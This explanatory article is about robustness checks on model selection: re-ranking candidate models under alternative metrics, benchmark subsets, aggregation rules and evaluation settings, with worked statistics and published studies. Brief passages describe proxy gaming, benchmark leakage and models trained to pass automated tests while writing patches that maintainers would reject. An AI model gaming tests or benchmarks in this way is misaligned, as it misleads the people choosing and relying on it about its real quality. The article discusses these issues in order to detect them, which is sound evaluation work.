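# Checking a model choice by re-ranking the candidates under other metrics

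## What the check does and why a chosen model may not stay first

Re-ranking under other metrics is a robustness check on model selection, the choice of one machine-learning model from several. People usually choose by an average over benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), a place on a public leaderboard, or the output of an automatic grader. These scores stand in for something harder to measure, such as how useful the model will be in daily work. The check is to rank the same models by other reasonable scores and see whether the chosen model still comes first.

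Suppose a software team in late 2025 is choosing among five coding models and consults SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. For each issue, a model writes a patch (a proposed code change), and an automatic grader runs tests on it. On 95 of these issues, the grader passed 63 patches by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61 by GPT-5, 60 by Claude Opus 4, 51 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 30 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team chooses Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leads by two patches.

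The counts are real and come from *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR asked whether the people who maintain these projects would accept such patches (a PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted for review). Four maintainers from three projects judged 296 patches without knowing who or what had written them. After adjustment for the maintainers' inconsistency, their acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the grader's pass rate.

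In this example, the five models are the candidates and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the winner. The grader's pass rate is the proxy metric, the score used to make the choice in place of the quality that matters. The maintainers' review is a gold evaluation, a more expensive and more trusted measurement of that quality that was not used in the choice. The terms "proxy" and "gold" were already in use in work on training models by reward. For instance, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tracked proxy and gold scores side by side. An alternative is any other metric, benchmark subset, evaluation setting or aggregation rule used to re-rank the candidates. An aggregation rule turns scores on several tasks into one ranking, usually by taking the mean score, though average rank is another option.

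A 24-point drop doesn't change which model wins if every model loses the same amount. The ranking can change when some models lose more than others, and METR found signs of this. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models, and it led Claude Opus 4 by only one patch on the grader. The check therefore tests whether a different reasonable measurement would have led to a different choice, which is a narrower question than whether the score is accurate.

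### Measuring how far two rankings disagree

The usual statistics for comparing rankings work on pairs of candidates. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, defines a reversal as a pair of models that two tasks rank in opposite orders. The reversal rate is the share of all pairs that are reversals. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones, and without ties it equals 1 minus twice the reversal rate.

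In this example, the proxy metric ranks five models in the order A, B, C, D, E, and X and Y are two alternative metrics. Five models make ten pairs.

| Ranking | Order | Reversed pairs | Reversal rate | Kendall's tau | Is A first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy metric | A B C D E | – | – | – | yes |
| Alternative X | B C A D E | A–B, A–C | 0.2 | 0.6 | no |
| Alternative Y | A C B E D | B–C, D–E | 0.2 | 0.6 | yes |

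The rankings under X and Y differ equally from the proxy metric's ranking, as measured by tau and reversal rate, but only X would have led a buyer to choose a different model. Winner retention captures this difference because it is the share of alternative metrics under which the original winner still ranks first, which is one half here.

More extreme examples show that tau alone is not enough to judge the choice of model. The order B A C D E has a tau of 0.8 with the proxy ranking, higher than either alternative in the table, but A is no longer first. The order A E D C B has a tau of −0.2, which most people would call no agreement at all, yet A is still first.

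Longer lists make this worse, because a swap at the top becomes one pair among many. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how models use software tools in financial tasks, ranks 13 models by the mean of nine metrics and includes a well-conducted check of this type. The check re-ranked the models with each metric dropped in turn, and also under other aggregation rules. Tau never fell below 0.974, and the same three models stayed on top. This is strong evidence that the ranking as a whole does not depend on any one metric. But 13 models make 78 pairs, and reversing a single pair gives a tau of 0.974. Both results would be the same if that pair were the top two models. Anyone using the ranking to pick one model would also want to know which model came first in each re-ranking.

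Some analysts therefore weight the pairs. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) calls standard tau a poor choice when the top ranks matter most, because it counts every pair equally, and uses a version that gives pairs near the top more weight. Each pair's weight is the sum of 1/rank over both models and both rankings. On the toy example, this weighted tau is about 0.45 for X and 0.72 for Y, so it does separate them. But it still summarizes the whole order, and winner retention measures more directly whether the chosen model stays first.

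Before any of this arithmetic, all scores need to run in the same direction, for example so that a higher number is always better. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* includes two tasks that both score the severity of a software vulnerability, but a higher number is better on one and a lower number is better on the other. If both are ranked from high to low, the order of the models appears to change drastically between them.

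### Why a winner can fall

The chosen model can lose first place under another metric for four reasons: sampling noise, a metric that measures a different quality, an artefact of the aggregation rule, or proxy gaming. These call for different responses, and the drop in rank alone does not show which one applies.

Sampling noise is probably the first explanation to consider. A benchmark is a finite sample of tasks, and another sample would have given slightly different scores. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with 173 models, two of them tied for the lead at 79.2%. They drew 268 tasks at random from the benchmark's 500, ranked all the models on those tasks, and repeated this 5,000 times. The tied leaders came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place model came first in 26.4%. Thirteen models formed a leading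 tier whose internal order the benchmark could not resolve. The method requires samples smaller than the benchmark, so the top ranks likely look a little less settled than they would on a fresh set of 500 tasks. When first place is this uncertain, the leader will often lose it under an alternative that measures exactly the same thing.

A model's fall in rank can also be correct. In medical image analysis, a common score called the Dice coefficient measures how much the region marked by a program overlaps with the region marked by an expert. It does not account for whether the boundary is right, as Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*. Where the boundary matters, a boundary metric may put another program first because it measures something different. Rankings of language models can also depend on the type of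 task. On LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that rankings diverged sharply between categories of prompt, with data processing and mathematics among the clearest cases. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) repeatedly built test sets of 1,000 questions under four sampling schemes, and found that changing the mix of questions could change the selected model while the leaderboard stayed broadly the same. The buyer then has to judge, without a statistic to settle it, which mix resembles the intended use.

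The aggregation rule can change which model ranks first even when the scores stay the same. Suppose one model scores 95, 60 and 60 on three tasks and another scores 70 on all three. The first model wins on the mean, 71.7 to 70, but loses on the median, 60 to 70, and on average rank, because it comes second on two of the three tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats a benchmark of many tasks as an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. The comparison fits because the same ballots can elect different candidates under different counting rules.

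Finally, proxy gaming is a rise in the proxy score without a matching rise in the quality it is meant to measure. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* reserves "benchmark gaming" for strategic action to lift a particular model's position. Here the term also covers accidents, because the harm to a buyer is the same. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes two routes. In "benchleaking", a benchmark's own test questions enter the training data, so the model partly recalls answers. In "benchmaxxing", developers optimise toward a benchmark without seeing its test set. The study recomputed scores on 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked wrong. On average, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base lost 16.6 points and MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.0, while Hy3-preview-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost no more than 1.5 each. A 15-point difference in losses is far larger than the usual gap between neighbours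 on a leaderboard, so leakage this uneven can decide which model ranks first.

### Goodhart's law

The worry about gaming is based on Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

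A simple model of why this happens is M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ (xi) is the discrepancy between them. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that selecting for a high M selects for both a high G and a high ξ. Suppose that G and ξ are independent and normally distributed across the candidates, and that G has four times the variance of ξ. A candidate 10 points above average on M is then, on average, 8 points above average on G. The other 2 points are discrepancy, which arises even if nobody games the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that every inexact metric has this effect, and they distinguish it from the adversarial case, in which another party exploits the metric for its own aims.

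How much harm selection does depends on how often very large discrepancies occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that with normal distributions the correlation between the measure M and the goal G fades only very slowly among the top candidates. If G has an upper limit and the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are not so rare, harder selection on M can lower G. They also simulated 100,000 versions of a toy recommendation algorithm, across which M and G had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest M scored only 986 on G, while the best version scored 56,539. The setting is invented, and they offer the result as suggestive only. Still, it illustrates more starkly than the five-model example that the candidate with the highest M can be a terrible choice even when M and G agree well across the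 whole set.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that G and ξ are independent. They also found a benign case, in which M loses its correlation with G at the top while G keeps rising. They propose combining several proxies for one goal as a possible defence. Re-ranking is more modest, since it compares the proxies without combining them. Each alternative metric has the form M′ = G + ξ′. If ξ′ is unrelated to ξ, any luck or gaming that raised the winner's score under M is absent under M′, so the winner tends to fall in the ranking. If the two discrepancies overlap, the winner may stay first because the same luck or gaming raises its score under both metrics. A fall may also come from ξ′, so disagreement between M and M′ does not show which is closer to G.

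### Why the check is cheap, and weaker than a gold evaluation

Most of the cost of evaluation comes from running the models and grading their output, and re-ranking can often skip both. Given a table of candidates and scores, the computation takes minutes. The FinTrace check needed only the metric values behind the published table. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) took 55 models that other researchers had described and found different winners on six of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a language benchmark. Shared archives make more scores available. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), for example, provides a common format and a community repository for evaluation results, and records the context needed to interpret each score.

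A gold evaluation costs far more than re-ranking. METR had to recruit maintainers by cold email and pay them by the hour, and its sample still covered only 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects. The measurement is also noisy. When METR showed the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, they accepted about 68% of them. But a gold evaluation measures the quality that matters, which re-ranking by any number of other proxies does not.

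Re-ranking the candidates under other metrics fails to reveal a flaw that all the metrics share. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) notes that if every model has memorised a benchmark to a similar degree, all the scores rise together and the order doesn't change. The buyer then picks the right model but expects too much of it. It is worse when the shared flaw favours one candidate. A model trained heavily to pass tests may lead on every benchmark that grades by tests, with a winner retention of 100%, and still write patches that maintainers send back.

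## Choosing the alternatives before looking at the results

The check starts with a written list of the other metrics, aggregation rules, benchmark subsets and evaluation settings that count as reasonable. A setting is anything about how the test runs that isn't part of the model, such as the wording of the prompt. The list has to be final before anyone re-ranks the candidates, because someone who picks the alternatives after seeing the results can usually get the verdict they want. For example, a vendor could list only the metrics under which its model stays first, and a competitor could do the opposite.

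*Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) recomputed the ranking from an existing benchmark comparison under every combination of four choices: the data sets, the performance measure, the way to fill in missing results and the aggregation method. By picking the combination, an analyst could have moved almost any method to almost any rank, including first or last. Tuning one choice at a time, which is more realistic, gave the analyst less freedom but still a remarkable amount. The data sets and the performance measure affected the ranking considerably more than the other two choices.

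### Two older versions of the check

Statisticians who rank countries faced this problem well before people ranked language models. They combine several statistics about a country into one number, called a composite indicator, much as a benchmark average combines tasks. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli, who co-wrote it, had already tested the robustness of published indices in this way.

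The Handbook's running example is the Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight statistics, including patents, internet use and years of schooling. With equal weights throughout, Finland ranks first of 23 countries by the arithmetic mean, second by the geometric mean and third by a rule that counts pairwise wins. South Korea ranks 5th, 16th and 9th by the same three methods.

To test the index, the analyst first lists the choices that could reasonably have been made differently. The Handbook's list includes whether to leave out one statistic, and how to fill in missing data, put the statistics on a common scale, weight them (with weights from 20 experts) and aggregate them. A computer then picks one option for each choice at random, recomputes the ranking and repeats this many times. This gives a range of ranks for each country, along with the average shift in rank, which is the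 mean absolute difference between countries' new and original ranks.

A further step finds out which choice is responsible. Let Y be a country's rank and Xᵢ one of the choices. The share of the variation that Xᵢ causes by itself is

Sᵢ = V(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / V(Y),

where V is the variance and E the average. In words: fix one choice, average the rank over all the others, see how much that average moves as the fixed choice changes, and divide by the total variance. In the technology index, the aggregation method had the most influence. But for most countries, more than half of the variance came from combinations of choices and not from any single one. The Netherlands, for example, did well when a geometric mean met one weighting scheme and badly when the pairwise rule met another. Changing one thing at a time, which is the natural way to run a quick check, would miss effects like this.

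The OECD guide concludes that the index is not robust *if* the options in the test reflect real disagreement among experts about how to build it. If no expert would defend some of the options, the wide ranges of ranks would be weak evidence about the index. The JRC has since applied the method to other people's indices at their developers' request. JRC (2017), for instance, varied the weights, the aggregation formula and the treatment of missing values in an index called CRI.

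Psychologists developed a similar method for data analysis. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, pointed out that the same raw data can produce many different data sets, one for each combination of choices about whom to exclude and how to code each answer. A multiverse analysis repeats the analysis on all of these data sets and reports the whole spread of results. Their example was a claim that fertility affects women's religious and political attitudes differently depending on relationship status. According to *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022), the effect depended heavily on such choices, especially on who counted as "single". That paper brought the method to machine learning, and *One Model Many Scores* (2023) extended it to evaluation choices, to stop people from picking whichever evaluation makes a model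 look fair.

Re-ranking a set of models under other metrics is a small multiverse analysis in which the result of interest is the winning model. As with any multiverse analysis, the main weakness is that the result depends on the alternatives chosen, which here are the other metrics.

### What an alternative should pass

An alternative metric belongs on the list if it is meant to measure the same quality as the proxy metric, practitioners use it, and its errors come from a different source than the proxy's. In the notation of the previous section, the two metrics then share the goal G, and their discrepancies ξ and ξ′ are unrelated.

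The most careful treatment of the same-quality requirement comes from Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*. They object that analysts tend to call options "arbitrary" without showing that they are. They sort decisions by what the analyst knows beforehand:

- If the options are about equally valid and precise and address the same question, they can go into one set together.
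- If one option is known to be better, the analyst should use it and leave the worse ones out.
- If the options probably differ but nobody knows which is better, each gets its own set, and the analyst reports the sets separately.

The last case is common with language models. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), a multiverse analysis of studies that classify text by computer, followed this advice and kept two kinds of regression apart because they estimate different quantities. Some of its combinations failed to run because certain classifiers left part of the text unclassified, and its charts mark these failures. A model-selection check should also mark the alternatives that failed, since dropping them without saying so is another way of choosing the list after seeing the results.

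Including every possible analysis can hide a real effect, as Del Giudice and Gangestad show with a simulation. They generated data on 300 imaginary people in which inflammation raises depression with a true effect of 0.20. They then combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers, which makes 1,216 analyses. The median estimate was 0.01. Applying their own criteria excluded about 99% of the analyses and left two sets of six, which differed in whether they controlled for fatigue. All six estimates lay between 0.14 and 0.16 in the set that matched how they had generated the data, and between −0.04 and 0.01 in the other.

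Winner retention is just as easy to distort. Suppose the winner stays first under two of four sound alternatives, a retention of 50%. Adding six light rewordings of the original prompt, all of which keep the winner first, raises retention to 80%. Adding six tiny benchmark subsets instead, with the winner first on only one, lowers it to 30%, although the models haven't changed. The sensible precaution is to group alternatives by what they vary, report retention for each group, and count near-duplicates once.

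Measures built from only a few survey questions cause problems because they are unreliable. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things measured. Del Giudice and Gangestad cite a 25-question survey with a reliability of about 0.80. They estimate that a single question from it has a reliability of about 0.14, and a set of four has 0.39. One multiverse analysis still included more than 15,000 measures built from fragments of questionnaires.

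You can identify noisy settings without using the candidates. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares settings for testing base language models (models before any instruction training) using checkpoints, the copies developers save during training. The tests were whether scores rise steadily during training, differ from chance, and rank consistently from checkpoint to checkpoint. Using several prompts helped throughout, but the best way to pose the task depended on the size of the model. A setting that does poorly on such tests is a weak alternative, whether or not it changes which candidate wins.

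The requirement that practitioners use an alternative mainly stops people from inventing an odd metric to change the winner. Such use is poor evidence that a metric is good. Reinke and colleagues examined 138 competitions in biomedical image analysis and found that 24% chose metrics based on common practice, which was often badly justified. A 2018 cell-segmentation contest introduced a "mean Average Precision" whose formula differed from that of the well-known metric of the same name, and influential later work copied it. The written list should therefore give each metric's formula as well as its name.

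### Metrics that cannot check each other

The Dice coefficient from the previous section shows why the source of the errors matters. People often report it beside intersection over union, or IoU, another measure of the overlap between the program's region and the expert's. Dice is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas, and IoU is the overlap divided by the area that the two regions cover together. If D is the Dice score for an image, then

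IoU = D / (2 − D).

A Dice score of 0.8 always corresponds to an IoU of 0.67, and a Dice score of 0.9 to an IoU of 0.82, so the two metrics rank all programs identically on any one image. Checking a Dice ranking with IoU does not confirm it, because both scores miss the same boundary errors.

Dice and IoU always rank programs the same way on a single image, but their averages over several images can rank them differently. Suppose one program has Dice scores of 1.00 and 0.60 on two images, and another has 0.81 on both. The second program leads on mean Dice, 0.81 to 0.80, but the first leads on mean IoU, 0.71 to 0.68, because mean IoU favors uneven results more than mean Dice does. The reversal adds no new information about any image, so it isn't independent evidence about which program is better.

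For this reason, Reinke and colleagues advise against combining related metrics in a ranking. They also note that the same metric can go by different names, such as sensitivity and recall. The organisers of three of the 138 competitions had unknowingly used two versions of the same metric.

Most alternatives are only partly tied to the original metric. If a benchmark's questions have leaked into a model's training data, the model keeps its advantage however the prompt is worded. Re-ranking the models under several prompts can still show whether the choice depends on an arbitrary setting, but it can't show whether the score is inflated. The same is true of using a second automatic grader that shares the first one's mistakes.

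For the software team that chose its coding model by SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of newer issues would be a good alternative because models are less likely to have seen the answers in training, although both benchmarks share the weaknesses of grading by tests. A score for code quality has different errors but covers only part of what the team wants, so it belongs in a separate set. Price per task may well decide the purchase, but it doesn't measure how good the patches are. A review by the team's own engineers would be a gold evaluation rather than an alternative.

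### Fixing the list

Researchers fix such lists by preregistration, which means depositing the plan in a form that reveals later changes. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of how rankings shift when only the evaluation changes, froze its plan at 14:59 on 3 October 2026. It stored a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone edits the text, and logged the time of each later change. According to the plan, three of the 13 training runs in one experiment predated the freeze.

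Mistakes in the plan will turn up afterwards. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its predictions, pass criteria, prompts and grading scripts before it generated any data. If the researchers later find a real flaw, they leave the original file unchanged, and it remains the reference for the experiments already run under it. For a re-ranking, the equivalent is to report the results under the original and corrected lists side by side.

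Timestamping the list of alternatives proves less in model selection than in a laboratory, because many benchmark scores are already public and someone who has seen them can choose a list whose outcome they already know. One solution is to write the list before the candidates exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, then registered the configurations on 25 March 2026, along with the rules for reading and excluding outputs. It tested the plan only on models released later and treated the first, Grok 4.20, as the confirmatory case. A company that buys models regularly could do the same by settling its list on last year's candidates and applying it to this year's.

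Another solution is to have someone else write the list. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) acknowledges that even a multiverse analysis lets its author add or omit options selectively, and proposes collecting the options from a crowd of researchers. For a purchase, two or three colleagues with no favourite among the models would probably be enough.

The document can be short. It should list each alternative metric with its version, its formula, whether higher or lower scores are better, and the reason for including it. It should also specify how to treat ties and missing scores, and how much disagreement will count as a warning.

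### SafetyRepro

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) applied a list fixed in this way to five benchmarks of model behaviour. It tested three small models with downloadable weights and 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B). The benchmarks were TruthfulQA (truthfulness), BBQ and CrowS-Pairs (social bias), ToxiGen (recognising implicit hate speech) and XSTest (refusing harmless requests). Each model answered the same 292 to 295 items per benchmark under every setting, so differences between settings could not come from different questions.

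Four things varied:

- the prompt template (four versions);
- the decoding, which was either greedy, where the model always takes its most probable next word, or random at a low or a higher temperature;
- the number of worked examples in the prompt (none, three or five);
- the scoring path, which either extracts an answer from the text that the model writes (free-form) or takes the answer option to which the model gives the highest probability (logprob).

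Logprob scoring makes sense only with greedy decoding, so four of the benchmarks have 48 settings each (36 free-form and 12 logprob). CrowS-Pairs allows only the 12 logprob settings. Across three models, this gives 612 cells, each with one score.

Li and colleagues included a value only if they could document its source, and they sorted the values into two tiers. The core tier holds settings close to the defaults of benchmarks and testing software. The stress tier adds a template that has the model reason step by step, and decoding at the higher temperature. They concede in their appendix that the core tier's low temperature is not a published default either. They stored a fingerprint of the rules file but did not deposit it with an outside registry, so they avoid the word "preregistration".

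Their main statistic, the flip rate, describes one pair of models, A and B, on one benchmark. Let N+ be the number of settings under which A scores higher, N− the number under which B does, and |C| the number of all settings, ties included. The flip rate is

min(N+, N−) / |C|.

Suppose model A wins under 15 of 48 settings, model B wins under 30, and they tie under 3. The flip rate is 15/48, or 0.31. It is 0 if either model never wins, and it cannot exceed 0.5.

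The flip rate differs from the reversal rate, which compares many pairs across two rankings, and from winner retention, which depends on which model the buyer chose. A buyer who used one of the 30 settings that put B ahead would find B still ahead in 29 of the other 47, a retention of 62%. A buyer who used one of the 15 that put A ahead would find A still ahead in only 14 of the other 47, or 30%. The flip rate is 0.31 for both buyers, although the second has much more reason to doubt the choice.

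The flip rate for a pair of models is above 0 exactly when at least two settings on the list put them in strictly opposite orders. A rate of 0 does not rule out ties, and a positive rate for one pair does not give the order of all three models. On a very short list, the size of the rate means little, since a two-two split among four settings already gives the maximum of 0.5. The rate also depends only on the direction of each difference, so a lead of one question counts as much as a lead of fifty.

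The table gives the highest flip rate among the three pairs of models and how many of the six possible orders of the models occurred.

| Benchmark | Settings, full list (core) | Highest flip rate, full list | Highest flip rate, core | Orders seen, full list (core) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 (27) | 0.479 | 0.407 | 5 (4) |
| BBQ | 48 (27) | 0.438 | 0.407 | 4 (3) |
| ToxiGen | 48 (27) | 0.354 | 0.444 | 5 (4) |
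| XSTest | 48 (27) | 0.292 | 0.333 | 6 (5) |
| CrowS-Pairs | 12 (9) | 0.250 | 0.000 | 3 (2) |

The maximum flip rate of 0.479 on TruthfulQA means that the less successful model of the most contested pair still won under 23 of the 48 settings. Leaving out the stress tier raises the maximum flip rate on ToxiGen and XSTest, so that tier does not account for most of the instability. All six orders occur on XSTest, so an evaluator could have put any of the three models first or last by choosing among the listed settings. Only five orders occur without the higher temperature. The number of orders also overstates the instability, because it gives a rare order as much weight as a common one, and XSTest has the lowest maximum flip rate of the four benchmarks with 48 settings. CrowS-Pairs shows the gap in the proposition, because its core settings produce two orders with a flip rate of 0, which can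 only happen with a tie.

The weakest point of the design is that one scoring path measures what a model writes, while the other measures which of several fixed answers it assigns the highest probability. By Del Giudice and Gangestad's criteria the two belong in separate sets, and Li and colleagues also report them separately. On TruthfulQA the highest flip rate is 0.361 among the free-form settings and 0 among the 12 logprob settings, which all give the same order. Part of the headline figure of 0.479 therefore comes from switching between measurements. The comparison between the two groups isn't quite fair, because the logprob settings never vary the decoding. On ToxiGen and XSTest the free-form settings alone give 0.361, slightly more than the full list, so mixing the two measurements doesn't explain the result there.

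Choosing the settings in advance did not prevent errors in the study's code. An audit after an earlier run found eight bugs, the worst of which cut the test question off the end of long prompts. Correcting the bugs changed one cell by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the published figures come from a complete rerun.

It is unclear how far the results carry over to larger models. Li and colleagues repeated four of the settings with Qwen-2.5-32B and Yi-1.5-34B. The spread of scores across settings shrank to almost nothing on ToxiGen, XSTest and CrowS-Pairs, but stayed wide on TruthfulQA and BBQ. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, it grew from 49 to 63 points. This test measured the spread of each model's scores, not how the models ranked, and even these larger models are far weaker than the ones most buyers now choose among. The flip rates are good evidence that settings alone can decide a comparison,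 but they don't reliably indicate how often that would happen with current frontier models.

Li and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B on TruthfulQA in three popular testing packages with nominally identical settings, and got scores of 46%, 62% and 68%. The experiment can't separate the causes of these differences, because the packages drew their own samples of 300 questions and presented the answer options differently. But if the written list specifies only "TruthfulQA, greedy decoding, no examples", without the package and its version, the evaluator can still choose among scores that differ by as much as 22 points.

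## Re-running the choice on other tasks and benchmark subsets

The easiest alternatives to run are subsets of the benchmark used to choose the model, because the scores already exist. These subsets share most of the full benchmark's errors, so they mainly show whether the win depends on one or two tasks.

Suppose three coding models have these scores:

| | Python | Java | SQL | Debugging | Documentation | Mean |
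|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 62 | 71 | 90 | 57 | 72 |
| Model B | 78 | 66 | 72 | 74 | 65 | 71 |
| Model C | 70 | 60 | 64 | 88 | 53 | 67 |
| A's lead over B | +2 | −4 | −1 | +16 | −8 | +1 |

Model A has the highest mean score. The analyst drops each task in turn, recomputes the mean and records the winner. A stays first in four of the five re-rankings but loses to B when debugging is dropped. The analyst can also find such reversals without recomputing the means, because dropping a task subtracts A's lead on that task from its total lead across all tasks. A falls behind a rival exactly when its lead on the dropped task is larger than its total lead over that rival. A leads B by 16 points on debugging but by only 5 in total, so it falls behind B when debugging is dropped.

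Dropping one task at a time can miss a win that depends on two tasks together, so the next step is to rank the models on every subset of a fixed size. Five tasks have ten subsets of three. Model A wins the six that include debugging, and model B wins the other four. Winner retention is 60%, but the pattern is more useful because it shows that debugging decides the choice.

Finally, the analyst changes the task weights. Equal weights give debugging 20% of the total. If the other tasks share the rest equally, A leads as long as debugging counts for more than about 15%. A buyer can compare that figure with the share of the model's work that will be debugging. Model C can't win under any weights, because A beats it on every task.

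The weights should reflect the intended use where possible. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) found that models' results on different prompts are correlated, and that accounting for this correlation can change the rankings on major benchmarks. When several tasks overlap heavily, one remedy is to average within each group of related tasks before averaging across groups.

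### How large the subsets should be

Let s be the standard deviation of the winner's lead over a rival across n tasks. Over random subsets of k tasks, the mean lead varies with a standard deviation of

s × √(1/k − 1/n).

With eight tasks, this is 0.13s for subsets of seven and 0.35s for subsets of four. The winner will usually stay the same more often when one task is dropped than when half are, so retention figures for different subset sizes aren't comparable. Half the tasks is a sensible default because the formula then gives s/√n, which is about how much the mean lead would vary between fresh sets of n similar tasks. Eight tasks have 70 subsets of four, but twenty tasks have 184,756 subsets of ten, so a random sample of subsets is enough for benchmarks with many tasks.

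Dropping one task out of many is an easy test for a ranking to pass. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) ranks models by how strongly fine-tuning (further training) makes them misbehave, averaged over 13 datasets. Leaving out any one dataset gave a ranking whose Spearman correlation with the original was at least 0.905. (Spearman's measure compares rank positions and, like tau, runs from −1 to 1.) The rankings stayed this similar even though the two datasets that agreed least had a correlation of only 0.33, because each dataset contributes just one thirteenth of the mean.

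*DashArena* (2026), a benchmark of eight models building interactive data dashboards, is a good example of the whole procedure. Removing one topic at a time reversed the order of at most two of the 28 pairs of models, and weighting all topics equally swapped only one pair, whose error ranges overlapped. The top model also stayed first in all 300 random samples of 100 of the 120 tasks. This last result is weaker evidence than it seems because, by the formula above, results from samples of 100 tasks vary less than half as much as results from samples of 60.

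Sometimes there is a good reason to prefer a particular subset. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) removed tasks that an audit had flagged as faulty from five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and the average score rose on all five. Even removing only the tasks with major faults changed the scores enough to matter for ranking decisions. If the chosen model loses on a subset without the faulty tasks, that result deserves more weight than a loss on a random subset.

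### The Benchmark Lottery

Re-ranking models on every combination of tasks largely comes from *The Benchmark Lottery*, which did this for four benchmarks. For SuperGLUE, it averaged the scores of 55 models over each combination of the eight tasks and counted how many different models came first.

| Benchmark | Models | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 55 | 8 language tasks | 6 different winners across the 70 four-task subsets |
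| VTAB | 32 | 19 image tasks | 12 different winners on single tasks, 20 across the 171 pairs of tasks |
| Long Range Arena | 11 | 5 tasks with long inputs | 7 different winners across 25 listed subsets |
| RL Unplugged | 7 | 46 Atari games, 9 control tasks | mean tau between one task and the overall ranking of 0.49 (games) and 0.54 (control) |

VTAB sorts its tasks into natural photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and tests of how a scene is laid out, and each group has a different winner. RL Unplugged tests agents that learn only from recorded data. Its seven agents make 21 pairs, so a tau of about 0.5 means that a typical game or control task reverses the order of about five of them.

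The Long Range Arena results best show how to find the tasks that a win depends on. BigBird, a Transformer variant built for long texts, leads on the full set of five tasks but doesn't win any of them. It does fairly well on every task, which gives it the highest mean. It stays first if either text classification or document retrieval is dropped, but loses first place if either ListOps (working out nested operations on lists) or Path (tracing paths in an image) is dropped. Without ListOps, Sparse Transformer and Performer take the top two places, although neither is in the top three on the full set. By the shortcut above, BigBird's lead over each of them on ListOps must be larger than its total lead over that model across all five tasks. A researcher with no interest in nested lists would have reason to look at those two models.

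### Why counting winners exaggerates

Six different models came first across the 70 subsets, but, like the count of orders in SafetyRepro, this number doesn't show how often each result occurred. One model could have won 65 subsets and five others one each. For a smaller group of SuperGLUE models, *The Benchmark Lottery* lists the top five on ten subsets, and four different models come first. Switch Transformer, the winner on the full benchmark, comes first on three subsets, second on six and fourth on one. Its retention is therefore 30%, but it is in the top two on nine of the ten subsets. Three weak models never reach the top five.

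Counting whole rankings exaggerates even more, since swapping two nearly equal models anywhere on the list creates a new ranking. The 70 four-task subsets of SuperGLUE produce almost 60 different orders of the top three. Many of the 55 models were probably nearly equal. They come from *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Fedus, Narang and colleagues, 2021), which tested proposed changes to the Transformer, the standard design for language models, in one shared setting and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) reproduced that finding with newer changes and larger models, and recommends training each model several times to measure the noise.

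Two SuperGLUE tasks are especially noisy. One of them, CB, has only 56 validation examples. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) found that CB scores had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across repeated training runs of the same model. A change of that size moves a four-task mean by 0.8 points, which may well be enough to change which model ranks first among candidates with similar scores.

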